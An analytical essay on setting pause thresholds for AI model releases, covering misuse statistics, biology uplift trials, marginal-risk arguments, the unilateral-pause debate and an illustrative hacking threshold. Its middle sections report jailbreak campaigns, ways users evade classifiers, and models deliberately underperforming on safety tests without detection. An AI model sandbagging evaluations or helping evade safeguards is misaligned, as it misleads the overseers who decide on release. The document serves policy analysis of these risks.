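If monitoring has a 10 percent chance of catching each case of misuse, it would miss all of them 35 percent of the time when there are 10 real cases, so finding none would be unsurprising. With 30 cases, it would miss them all about 4 percent of the time. Statisticians conventionally rule out numbers of cases that would produce such a result less than 5 percent of the time, which gives an upper bound of about 30 cases in 10 million conversations, or 3 per million. A shortcut called the rule of three gives the same bound by dividing 3 by the chance of catching each case (3 / 0.1 = 30).

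The 10 million conversations affect the rate of misuse but not the bound of 30 cases. To lower that bound, the developer has to catch a larger share of misuse. If its monitors had a 50 percent chance of catching each case, the bound would drop to about 5. With a 1 percent chance, it would rise to about 300. OpenAI had almost no chance of catching misuse of the GPT-2 versions that people could download and run in private, so finding none put almost no limit on how much there was.

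A developer can estimate its catch rate by having staff send disguised harmful requests. If the monitors caught 10 out of 100, the true rate could plausibly be from 5 to 18 percent, and the upper bound on real cases would be about 60 at the lowest rate and 17 at the highest. Even this range is too optimistic if real attackers disguise their requests better than the staff do. The calculation also assumes that the monitors catch or miss each case independently. If one group sent 30 requests with the same disguise, the monitors might miss all 30 for the same reason.

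### Ten thousand flags and 90 real cases

A monitor that flags many conversations can mislead a developer too. Suppose one conversation in 100,000 is harmful, and a classifier catches 90 percent of the harmful ones while wrongly flagging 0.1 percent of the rest. In 10 million conversations, it would produce these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful conversations | 90 | 10 |
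| 9,999,900 harmless conversations | About 10,000 | About 9,989,900 |

Only 90 of the roughly 10,090 flags are correct, or under 1 percent. The classifier may still be worth using to block requests, because it stops most of the harmful ones and interrupts only one harmless conversation in a thousand. But it is nearly useless for counting misuse. If the number of harmful conversations doubled, flags would rise by 90, and chance alone could easily produce a change that large.

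A misuse threshold therefore has to be based on cases that somebody has checked. At five minutes each, checking 10,090 flags would take about 840 hours. A developer could reduce the work by checking a random sample or by using a slower, more accurate classifier first.

People can't always tell whether a case is misuse, either. Anthropic described five biological research projects that could have supported weapons development, but did not claim that any of the scientists meant harm. In one, a user had Claude draft a grant application about how the virus family that includes smallpox evades the immune system. Someone could use the findings to weaken such a virus or make it more dangerous. Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to state institutions it considers adversarial and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. A company that promised to pause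 after one confirmed case of biological misuse would have to decide what "confirmed" means when it can't establish intent.

The developer must also choose what to count. In April 2026, Anthropic found that a Chinese company was using Claude to play more than 4,700 fake people on dating apps. Over two weeks, these profiles exchanged about 2.36 million messages with at least 25,000 users. The company's instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary role-playing app, and no single exchange revealed the fraud. A developer could count this as one operation, at least 25,000 victims or about 2.36 million harmful messages. Only the last two counts would exceed a threshold of 1,000 cases.

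### Why trials with vetted users look safe

A limited release to vetted users also produces misuse figures, which will usually be low. Suppose one person in 10,000 would try to do serious harm with a model, and vetting turns away 99 percent of such people. Among 10,000 approved users, the expected number of malicious ones is 0.01, so there is a 99 percent chance that the group contains none. In that case, the developer will find no misuse whether the model is harmless or extremely dangerous. If the developer then opened the model to 100 million people, about 10,000 would be malicious.

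More effective vetting makes a trial less informative about everyone else. Approved users also have employers and contracts to consider, and they know that the developer may be monitoring them. For these reasons, the low misuse rate among DALL-E 2's first users was a poor guide to how the public would behave.

Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that it had found no malicious hacking with its Fable or Mythos models. This is mildly encouraging, but only approved users could use Mythos. The public could use Fable for only part of the period, and classifiers blocked most hacking requests. This finding is therefore stronger evidence about the vetting and the classifiers than about what people would do with the underlying model.

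A trial with vetted users can still show whether the model is useful for legitimate work and how often its safeguards interfere with it, and it can also test the vetting. ShinyHunters affiliates stole keys that companies used to connect their software to AI models, and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations. An attacker could use stolen keys like these to get in through an approved customer's account. Insiders are harder still to stop because, as *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) points out, they can bypass identity checks, permissions and monitoring. To learn what malicious outsiders could do before they have access, a developer has to pay testers to behave like them.

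### Successful jailbreaks

A successful jailbreak proves that a safeguard can fail, but it doesn't show how many people will find the same method or how much damage they could do with it. Amazon's researchers got past the safeguards on Fable 5, for instance, but Anthropic found that weaker public models could produce the same results.

A high refusal rate can also mislead, because it gives little protection against an attacker who needs only one working method and can use it repeatedly. Anthropic caught one AI developer sending Claude more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique to make it reveal its hidden reasoning. Claude rejected the vast majority, but the developer then used the successful techniques in a much larger attack.

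Failing to find jailbreaks is limited evidence that a model resists them. If all of a test team's 1,000 varied attempts fail, the true success rate could still be 0.3 percent, by the rule of three. At that rate, an attacker making 1,000 attempts would have a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attackers may also know methods that the testers don't.

In a study of 57 novices working on biology problems, 89.6 percent reported little difficulty getting AI models to give them information that has both harmful and harmless uses, despite the models' safeguards (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*). This suggests that safeguards in 2025 rarely kept people from such information. It does not show that the safeguards would have failed to block direct requests for help making a weapon, because developers let models answer many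 dual-use questions so that ordinary scientists can benefit.

People can also avoid safeguards without a jailbreak. The group in Yemen divided its work among many sessions so that no single session revealed the purpose. The operator of a platform for virologists used a competitor's more permissive model for requests that Claude would refuse. Another researcher, planning bird flu experiments, used two of Anthropic's weaker models because the classifiers on the stronger ones blocked this work. Anthropic judged that the weaker models gave mostly clerical help. The safeguards did not stop the research, but they probably reduced Claude's contribution to it, a benefit that a count of jailbreaks would not show.

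### Trials with novices

Uplift trials can measure how much a model helps its users before any real attack occurs. The largest public trial in a biology laboratory found little effect. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on tasks that together resembled the process of making a virus, using a harmless virus as a substitute. Half had only the internet, and the other half also had leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers.

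Of the 77 people with models, 4 completed the core tasks (5.2 percent), compared with 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6 percent). The difference was well within what chance could produce. But people with models did better on four of the five individual tasks. For example, 68.8 percent of them succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3 percent of the internet group. When Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in one statistical model, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

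The trial is good evidence against a tenfold effect, but it can't rule out a doubling. So few people finished that, by a rough calculation, a trial this size would probably miss a true rise from 6.6 to 13.2 percent. The participants also struggled to get the right help. Models often gave them wrong genetic sequences and materials, and both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource.

Zhang and colleagues found a much larger effect with models from the same period. Their novices worked on biology problems at a computer, for up to 13 hours on the longest tasks. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (plausible range 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. The models often did better alone than with a novice, so more skilled users might have benefited more.

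The two results are compatible because planning an experiment takes different skills from carrying it out. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study with employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, starts from the observation that an untrained person often lacks skill more than knowledge. A threshold based on uplift therefore has to specify the task as well as the ratio. A developer that promised to pause if its model doubled a novice's performance would have had to pause on Zhang and colleagues' result but could have continued on Hong and colleagues'. Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4 had measured a 2.53-fold uplift, according to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026).

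A pause threshold also has to specify which users it covers. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* warns that state programmes and other well-equipped groups may gain less in relative terms, because they start from a higher level, and still become more dangerous. If a model raised a novice's chance of success from 1 to 3 percent and an expert team's from 50 to 70 percent, the novice's chance would triple, while the team's would rise by a factor of only 1.4. But the team would gain 20 percentage points and the novice only 2, and a trial with students cannot detect the team's gain.

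Such trials are also slow, as Anthropic had found with the wet-lab trial it supported. Hong and colleagues published their results about six months after the participants finished, and one of the trial's senior authors wrote in a post for METR (2026) that in-depth studies often don't fit into commercial release cycles. A company would have to either delay every model by months to wait for a trial or rely on the previous trial, which tested a weaker model.

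### Marginal risk and the developer next door

The choice of baseline can affect whether a release looks acceptable on this evidence. In November 2026, the startup Reflection AI justified publishing the weights of its model Beam by arguing that the release added no risk beyond what other open models had already created. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives enough detail to check this argument against the steps that Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues proposed in 2024.

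They would first have a developer specify the threat. Reflection AI did this clearly for biology, defining the threat as a novice planning how to recreate the 1918 influenza virus. In its trial, 20 people without a scientific education had five hours to write a plan. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, whose weights were already public. A specialist then scored the plans, but nobody tested them in a laboratory.

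The next steps are to establish the existing risk and show how much the release adds to it. In a trial reported by Reflection AI, the average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3. But nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi users scored zero, and one Kimi user earned about 85 percent of that group's points. Reflection AI acknowledged that the difference was not statistically significant, but still concluded that neither model gives novices material help. The trial can't support that conclusion, because no comparison group used only the internet. Groups of ten are also too small, because even if all ten users had scored zero, up to about a quarter of such users might score above zero.

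Reflection AI's other tests gave mixed results. Beam scored 61 percent on a test of practical knowledge about dangerous pathogens, the highest of 13 open models, though four others were within about a point of it. It ranked eleventh on a test of evading DNA suppliers' screening, but fifth when testers took the best of three attempts. A persistent attacker would care more about the second ranking. Kapoor and colleagues also want developers to ask how hard the added risk is to defend against, so a model's ability to evade an existing defence deserves particular weight.

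The evidence makes it plausible that Beam adds little biological risk to a world that already has Kimi K3. It is much less informative about whether that world is safe. Critics of marginal risk object that the standard lets every developer justify a release by pointing to another developer's model. If two companies have equally dangerous models, each can truthfully say that releasing its own would add almost no risk as long as the other's is available, yet the public would be safer if neither were released. A standard that allows each release to add 5 percent to the existing risk would also allow fifteen releases to about double it.

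The objection is strongest when a developer points to a hosted model. The other company could still withdraw that model, perhaps because of the same evidence, and both could agree to stop. But nobody can recall the weights of Kimi K3, so a developer that withheld an equivalent model would protect few people from a determined attacker while denying the model to legitimate users. The virology platform's move to a competitor shows that people switch when one company refuses them. But the bird flu researcher got less help after the safeguards blocked the stronger models, so a developer should not assume that every blocked user will find an equal substitute.

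A developer's own releases can also raise the baseline. Anthropic accuses Moonshot, the maker of the Kimi models, of collecting Claude's answers to train its own models, and attributes more than 23 million exchanges to it between May and July 2026. In its own research, Anthropic found that a model trained this way can gain dangerous abilities even if few of the answers concern biology or hacking, and that Claude's safeguards do not carry over. Anthropic has a commercial reason to complain about a competitor copying its product. If it is right about the effect, though, a company that releases a strong hosted model helps create models with weaker safeguards, which the next company will cite as part of the baseline.

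Marginal risk is a sound measure of what one release would change, but a poor test of how much danger people should accept. Developers could compare a new model both with existing models and with no AI. Suppose that 1 percent of novices complete a dangerous task without AI, 8 percent with existing models and 9 percent with the new one. The new model raises the success rate by one percentage point over existing models, but by eight over no AI. If a developer reports only the first figure, readers can easily overlook the second.

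### Which harms a developer can afford to count

Counting cases of misuse works best for harms that are frequent, easy for reviewers to recognise and limited in the damage each one causes. Grok's sexualised images met the first two conditions, though those of children required action at the first confirmed case. Counting also suits spam and common scams. For each of these harms, a developer can learn from early cases and prevent most of the later ones.

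Extortion and fraud that use AI are hard to count because a single operation can hurt thousands of people while looking innocent in any one conversation. A developer would do better to count confirmed operations and their victims than flagged messages. Influence campaigns also need a measure of reach, since one successful campaign can matter more than many unread ones.

Biological weapons and attacks that could disable a power grid are too severe for a developer to wait for evidence of misuse. The first confirmed case might kill thousands of people, and the absence of earlier cases is weak evidence that the risk is low. Suppose a government would accept a 1 in 1,000 chance per year that a model contributes to such a disaster. By the rule of three, it would take about 3,000 years without a disaster to show with 95 percent confidence that the risk was that low. For these harms, a developer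 has to base its decision on tests of the model's abilities and safeguards, despite the wide uncertainty in the trials with novices.

A confirmed attempt to build a biological weapon with a model's help would be a strong reason to restrict the model, even if the attempt failed. The absence of such attempts is a much weaker reason to relax safeguards. Google DeepMind allows for weaker safeguards where past misuse has been rare, which is reasonable for common scams because data on them can be plentiful. But for a weapon that one group might build once, the data could include no attempts until the year the group built it.

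## Whether the reasons for limited release can fix a threshold in advance

When a harm is too severe to wait for it to happen, a developer has to base its threshold on its reasons for caution and the tests it can run before release. The table compares ten cases in which a developer or government limited a model or required stronger safeguards for it.

| Case | Stated reason | Evidence at the time | Trigger named beforehand? | Action | Condition for ending it |
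|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | Fake news, spam, impersonation; practice for the field | Samples and partners' studies | No | Larger sizes held back | None |
| DALL-E 2, 2022 | Abusive images | Few flagged images among trusted users | No | Waiting list | Better filters, no level given |
| Claude, 2022 | Speeding up a race | Lead over public models | No | Held back | A narrower lead, no figure given |
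| Claude Opus 4, 2025 | Help with weapons | Tests that could not rule it out | Yes | Stronger safeguards at release | No pause to end |
| Grok, January 2026 | Sexualised edits of real people | Huge numbers of public images | No | Restricted after nine days | None |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Time for defenders to patch | Working exploits | No | Vetted access only | Strong safeguards, no level given |
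| Fable 5, June 2026 | A jailbreak; foreign access | One jailbreak report | No | Withdrawn for almost three weeks | Unpublished |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Hacking ability | Tests by OpenAI and the government | Not for the limit | About 20 customers at first | Unpublished |
| GPT-6 Astra, August 2026 | Attacks without human help | A complete browser attack | Yes | Some work suspended; exploit writing blocked for the public | Safeguards that OpenAI judges sufficient |
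| Anthropic's next models, November 2026 | Weak misuse classifiers | Unpublished | Only an unpublished standard | Held back | Classifiers "improve" |

Only Opus 4 and Astra met a trigger their developers had published beforehand, and both went on general release with stronger safeguards. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public, though no rule required it to.

A developer can therefore be cautious without a threshold. But outsiders then can't tell whether it would be equally cautious with a more profitable model. Another reason to decide early, according to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, is that companies have strong incentives to argue in hindsight that a risk was acceptable, which is harder to do if they have already set a limit.

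### From a reason to a rule

Karnofsky calls a promise of this kind an if-then commitment: if a model can do a certain dangerous thing, the developer must have certain protections in place, and must wait if it doesn't. The argument for turning a reason for caution into such a promise has five premises:

1. The reason identifies a harm.
2. The harm has a sign that somebody can measure.
3. The sign appears before most of the damage happens.
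4. The developer will act on the sign.
5. Acting lowers the total risk, including the risk from other companies' models.

Some reasons fail on the first premise because they don't concern a harm. OpenAI wanted the GPT-2 release to give the field practice in withholding models, and it kept GPT-3's weights private partly because selling access would pay for its research. Nothing OpenAI could have observed would have given it grounds to stop for either reason. Wanting practice can justify a schedule, such as the fixed release date Hugh Zhang proposed for GPT-2, but it can't justify a threshold.

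The jailbreak of Fable 5 and foreigners' access to it were separate concerns, so each would have needed its own threshold.

### Which harms have a measurable sign

Hacking is the easiest of the severe harms to measure. An exploit either takes control of a test machine or fails, and a second team can rerun it to check. Sexualised images are also easy to recognise. Help with biological weapons is much harder to measure, since results from trials with models from the same period ranged from no clear effect to a fourfold improvement. The effect of propaganda is also hard to measure, because readers may find an article credible without changing their minds.

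A model might also hide the signs that it has crossed a threshold. Raman and colleagues describe a model that recognises a weapons test and deliberately does badly on it, convincing its developer that it is safe to release. They recommend treating a model as an intolerable risk if it can substantially and persistently deceive its evaluators. OpenAI's testers found that Astra could do badly on purpose without being detected when they told it to. A threshold based on test results therefore also needs a test for whether the model is deliberately underperforming.

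### Whether the sign comes early enough

A developer can test a model for hacking ability before anyone else has it. With Grok, the first few hundred images could have served as a warning, because most of the harm came later. A leak of weights is a poor warning sign, because copies are already out by the time the developer discovers it.

Raman and colleagues want thresholds that prevent harm rather than trigger a response after it occurs, and they argue for "good, not perfect" limits while data are scarce. In early 2025, months before the widespread use of Grok to undress people in photographs, they recommended a limit that a model would cross by complying with requests for illegal sexual images or other illegal toxic content. xAI could have tested Grok against this limit in an afternoon with a set of photographs. Taken literally, though, the limit would rule out almost any image generator,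 since a persistent user will eventually get something past the filters. A developer would also have to specify how many attempts testers make and how many may succeed.

### Whether developers act, and whether it helps

OpenAI acted on its suspicion about Astra within a day, while Anthropic dropped its promise to pause as its higher thresholds came closer. But OpenAI gave up far less by suspending some work than Anthropic would have by halting its main business. O'Brien, Ee and Williams expected companies to resist withdrawing models that other products depend on. A promise to hold back an unreleased model is therefore easier to believe than a promise to withdraw one already on sale.

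Outside checks can help. According to Williams and Freund, a third party reviews each year whether Anthropic has followed the main procedural commitments in its policy. Such a reviewer can confirm that the company ran a test on time, which is different from deciding that the result was bad enough to stop a release. Williams and Freund also think a pause under the old policy would have credibly signaled danger and could have pushed others to act. If so, a threshold can also reduce risk from models it doesn't cover.

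Acting on the sign did not always lower the total risk. Once two students had published a copy of GPT-2, OpenAI protected few people by withholding its own. Withdrawing Fable 5 deprived defenders of a tool and, if Anthropic's tests were right, did little to hinder attackers. Limiting Mythos Preview did more good, since public models were months behind it at writing exploits. Restricting Grok early would have helped even though other image generators existed, because Grok posted its pictures directly to a large social network.

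Hacking meets the five premises best. Grok's images meet all but one, because xAI showed little willingness to act. The argument for a threshold on biological weapons is weaker because the measurements are so uncertain, but the possible damage is a reason to set one with a wide margin.

### Where the number comes from

Even when all five premises hold, they show only that some threshold would help, not how high it should be. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* proposes starting from the amount of risk people are willing to accept, as other industries do. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and land safely should not exceed one in a billion per hour of flight. Britain's nuclear regulator considers a yearly risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. In many industries,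 companies must reduce a risk that falls between two such limits until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth.

A developer would then work backwards from the accepted risk to the ability that would produce it. In a simplified form, the risk that a model adds in a year is

added risk = (number of groups that try) × (share that get past the safeguards) × (rise in each group's chance of success).

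Suppose a regulator accepts an added chance of 1 in 1,000 per year that a model helps somebody disable a power grid. Suppose 200 groups try each year, each has a 1 in 100,000 chance without the model, and the safeguards stop none of them. The model can then raise each group's chance by at most 0.5 in 100,000, so the developer has to stop at an uplift of 1.5. The limit rises to an uplift of 6 if only 20 groups try, or if 200 try and the safeguards stop 90 percent of them.

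The calculation gives a way to choose between stopping at double and stopping at five times, but the answer depends on the number of attackers, which nobody knows well. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* says that companies know what their models can do, while governments have the intelligence about who might attack. It also says that companies have mostly considered whether a model could cause a disaster, not how likely one is, which can make their thresholds too strict.

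Somebody must also decide how much risk to accept. This means weighing harms against benefits, deciding how much safety measures may cost, and choosing how cautious to be when all these estimates are uncertain. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* concludes that regulators have the most legitimacy to make this decision. A developer can use its reason for caution to work out what to measure, but the threshold's level has to come from a decision about acceptable risk.

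### Outdated tests and ways around a fixed line

Tests of AI models go out of date quickly. In 2026, leading models reached perfect scores on both ExploitBench and a set of hacking puzzles. A 90 percent threshold on either test would soon have stopped distinguishing between leading models.

A developer can avoid much of this problem by defining the threshold as an outcome, such as taking full control of a fully updated browser, and having testers use the browser that is current at the time. The test then gets harder as defenders improve their software, which is appropriate because the danger also depends on those defences. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* suggests keeping a direct limit on estimated risk as a backup in case a capability threshold becomes outdated.

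Companies can also evade a fixed threshold by testing too gently, delaying confirmation of a result until their safeguards are ready, or changing the rule. A limit on risk gives them a further incentive to underestimate it. One proposed remedy is to have separate assessors estimate each stage of a biological attack, from the idea to the release of the weapon, so that nobody judges the whole. This makes it harder to aim for a particular answer, but small biases still compound. If five assessors each estimate their stage 20 percent too low, the combined estimate is about a third of what it should be (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

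Having outsiders run the test would remove more of the temptation. A developer could also treat a model as over the threshold once the developer can no longer rule that out, as Anthropic did with Opus 4, so that lenient or unfinished testing would no longer delay what the threshold requires.

### Whether judgement works better than rules

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview on judgement alone, and its reasons are sound. OpenAI also used judgement when it chose the stricter rating for Astra. A rule to withdraw any model after any jailbreak would have taken every leading model off the market.

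*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* partly accepts this objection. It recommends using risk estimates to inform decisions but not to determine them, because the estimates are still unreliable. Crossing a limit might require a company to run deeper tests, or to notify its board or a regulator, which could have the power to veto the release.

But judgement worked badly for Fable 5, when neither the company nor the public knew what standard the Commerce Department was applying. A company can keep most of the benefits of both judgement and a fixed threshold by treating the threshold as the default. It could depart from the threshold in an unusual case, but would have to announce this before the release and give its reasons.

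The consequences of crossing a threshold should also be limited. Karnofsky saw pressure on Anthropic's staff not to declare that a threshold had been crossed. That pressure would have been weaker if the declaration had only delayed one product.

### The argument over pausing alone

A company that pauses by itself may lose its lead to less careful rivals. Scott Alexander made this argument on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, in *Against SURA*, a post that set off a long dispute in November 2026. SURA stands for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness". Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Alexander's definition in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. Under SURA, companies that take the danger of AI seriously must stop even if they expect the race to continue without them. Their employees, including those who work on safety, should quit, and worried countries should restrict AI without waiting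 for others.

Alexander would prefer a global pause (Plan A) but doubts it will happen. Under his fallback, Plan C, the more careful companies would stay ahead and use their lead to make advanced AI safer. He argues that persuading those companies to stop now would ruin the fallback. Decker (2026) makes a similar economic argument in *Three Points About AI Safety*, a post sponsored by the company Mechanize, though he says his views are independent of the company. Decker argues that precautions are expensive, so a company needs a lead and some market power to afford them. If the leaders paused, he argues, the companies behind would catch up and everyone would take more risks.

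The lead may be too short for this plan. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, expects Anthropic to have less than a month's lead when it wants to use that lead for safety. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, which is only somewhat more encouraging.

The safety researcher Geoffrey Irving replied that Alexander had attacked a weak version of the idea. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) proposes that a leading company stop its largest training runs, and perhaps its smaller-scale capabilities research. The company would define the pause to suit its own teams and move the affected staff to alignment and product work. If others did not follow, it would resume training, having lost some time but not permanently left the race.

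Irving also disputes the idea that companies will more readily promise to pause if the promise applies only when their rivals pause too. A company that has made such a promise must decide whether its rivals are cooperating, usually from ambiguous evidence, and companies rarely act on such evidence. Anthropic's current duty to delay has this problem, but a threshold based on the company's own model avoids it.

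Other critics objected to the fallback on moral grounds. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argued in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that people should act in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. Plan C fails this test because every company can believe it is the careful one and should therefore speed up.

Alexander answered that his second choice, after a mutual pause, is for the most safety-minded companies to agree on a pause among themselves. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes him as writing that people who want peace don't demand that Ukraine surrender. Pace instead compares the careful companies to citizens who plan to overthrow Mexico's government before the drug cartels can, promising to restore democracy afterwards. In Pace's analogy, unlike Alexander's, the more careful side is itself a threat.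 If a careful company's own model could escape human control, a rival's recklessness does little to justify building it.

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, takes a position between them in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. Carlsmith thinks even limited or temporary restraint can make a significant difference, but that its advocates should accept that the options actually available may sometimes not be worth the trade-offs.

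### What carries over to holding back a release

All of these writers are mainly concerned with the research that makes models more capable. Under Irving's plan, a company would stop that research but keep selling products. In Alexander's earlier dialogue *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a character similarly points out that a pause in training would let people keep using existing models. A company that pauses a release does nearly the reverse, because it continues the research and gives up the sales.

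The argument about losing the lead is much weaker for releases, because a company that withholds a finished model still has the model and everything it learned from making it. Withholding may even protect the lead, because rivals can't train their own models on the withheld model's answers. But the company loses revenue, and a long pause could leave it with less money for research and safety.

Irving's idea of resuming if others don't follow also needs changing. In a research pause, the company resumes because pausing without its rivals no longer achieves its purpose. A release pause can still protect people as long as attackers can't get an equivalent model elsewhere, even if no rival has paused. When to end a release pause should therefore depend on what attackers can get rather than on whether competitors have made the same promise.

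However, a release pause can't settle the dispute over Plan C. It does nothing about a model that is dangerous inside the company, and it could help a company carry out Plan C, since the company could still use its strongest model privately.

### An illustrative threshold for hacking ability

The following example rule specifies every part of a pause threshold for a model with strong hacking abilities. A developer or regulator could reasonably choose different numbers.

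| Part | Illustrative rule |
|---|---|
| What to measure | Outside testers turn off the model's safeguards and give it a day on each of ten widely used, well-defended and fully updated programs. They also check whether it is holding back. |
| What level is too high | Without human help, the model finds an unknown flaw in at least one program and writes an exploit that takes full control of it. Failure to rule this out counts as crossing the line. |
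| How long the developer has | 24 hours after the testers report. |
| What it must do | Hold an unreleased model back from general release, or restrict a released one to vetted defenders. Other customers keep or return to the previous model. |
| Who decides | The outside testers. The developer can't overrule them. |
| What ends the pause | Testers make 3,000 varied attempts to get such an exploit from the public version, with its safeguards on, and all of them fail. The pause also ends if anyone can download another model's weights and get the same result. |
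| What restarts it | A confirmed jailbreak that produces such an exploit from the public version, unless the developer fixes it within the 24 hours. |
| How the rule can change | The developer gives a year's notice before weakening it. |

At 20 minutes each, 3,000 attempts take 1,000 hours. If all of them fail, the true success rate is probably below 1 in 1,000, by the rule of three. Someone who tried 100 times could still have almost a 10 percent chance of succeeding at least once at that rate, so the developer would also need to watch for repeated attempts and close the accounts responsible.

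Another company's model ends the pause only if its weights are public, since its developer could still withdraw a hosted model. This exception means that one careless developer could end the pause for all the others by publishing a dangerous model. Without it, though, a company would have to withhold its own model long after attackers had an equivalent, and would probably abandon the rule.

A developer that wanted to publish its weights could not rely on passing the 3,000 attempts, because users can remove the safeguards. Under this rule, it would have to keep a model above the threshold on its own servers until equivalent weights were public.

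### Applying the illustration to the cases

| Case | Would the rule have triggered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, DALL-E 2, Claude in 2022 | No | The developers feared other harms |
| Claude Opus 4 | Probably not | Even the later Opus 4.6 rarely turned browser crashes into exploits |
| Grok's image editing | No | The harm had nothing to do with hacking |
| Mythos Preview | Probably | It found unknown flaws and wrote complete exploits |
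| Fable 5 | Probably, before release | It had Mythos-level abilities behind its safeguards |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Unclear | It built no complete browser attack alone, but researchers used it to exploit Linux flaws |
| GPT-6 Astra | Yes | It took control of a computer through a well-defended browser |
| Anthropic's next models | Very likely | Anthropic described them as more capable than models already past this level |

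For Mythos Preview, the result would have depended partly on which ten programs the testers chose. Anthropic had removed some of Firefox's defences for its best-known test, so that test alone would not have been enough. If the rule had triggered, Anthropic would have had to limit the model to defenders, as it did anyway. But everyone would have known in April what a public version had to achieve.

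Fable 5 would have needed to pass the 3,000-attempt test before its release on June 9. It might have passed, since the bug bounty produced no universal jailbreak in 1,000 hours, but AISI's progress towards one makes this uncertain. Once the model was on sale, Amazon's jailbreak would probably not have restarted the pause, because it did not give full control of a well-defended program.

The test would have been hardest for Astra, which refused 91.5 percent of forbidden requests in OpenAI's jailbreak tests. At that rate, about 255 of 3,000 attempts would have got past its refusals. Many of those answers would have fallen short of a complete exploit, and OpenAI's classifiers would have caught others, but a single complete exploit would have delayed the release. Whether a delay would have been worthwhile depends on how much the public version was helping defenders at the time.

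The rule would have done nothing about Grok, which caused the most visible harm of all these cases. A developer needs a separate threshold for each kind of harm it takes seriously. The threshold for sexualised images would be based on the number of images rather than exploits.

After April 2026, most new leading models would probably have crossed the capability threshold. The first test would then have been of little use, and the decision to release would have depended almost entirely on the 3,000 attempts. This is reasonable, because safeguards separate a model like Fable 5 from one like Mythos 5, but it means that a capability threshold may be useful only briefly before a safeguard standard has to replace it.

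The illustration also benefits from hindsight. Its threshold is a complete exploit because Mythos Preview and Astra showed that models could write one. A developer drafting a rule in 2023 might well have chosen a score on hacking puzzles, and would have had to rewrite the rule by the time Mythos Preview solved them all. A requirement to give a year's notice before weakening the rule would have let the developer replace the puzzles with a harder test, but only if the new test was at least as likely to stop a dangerous model.
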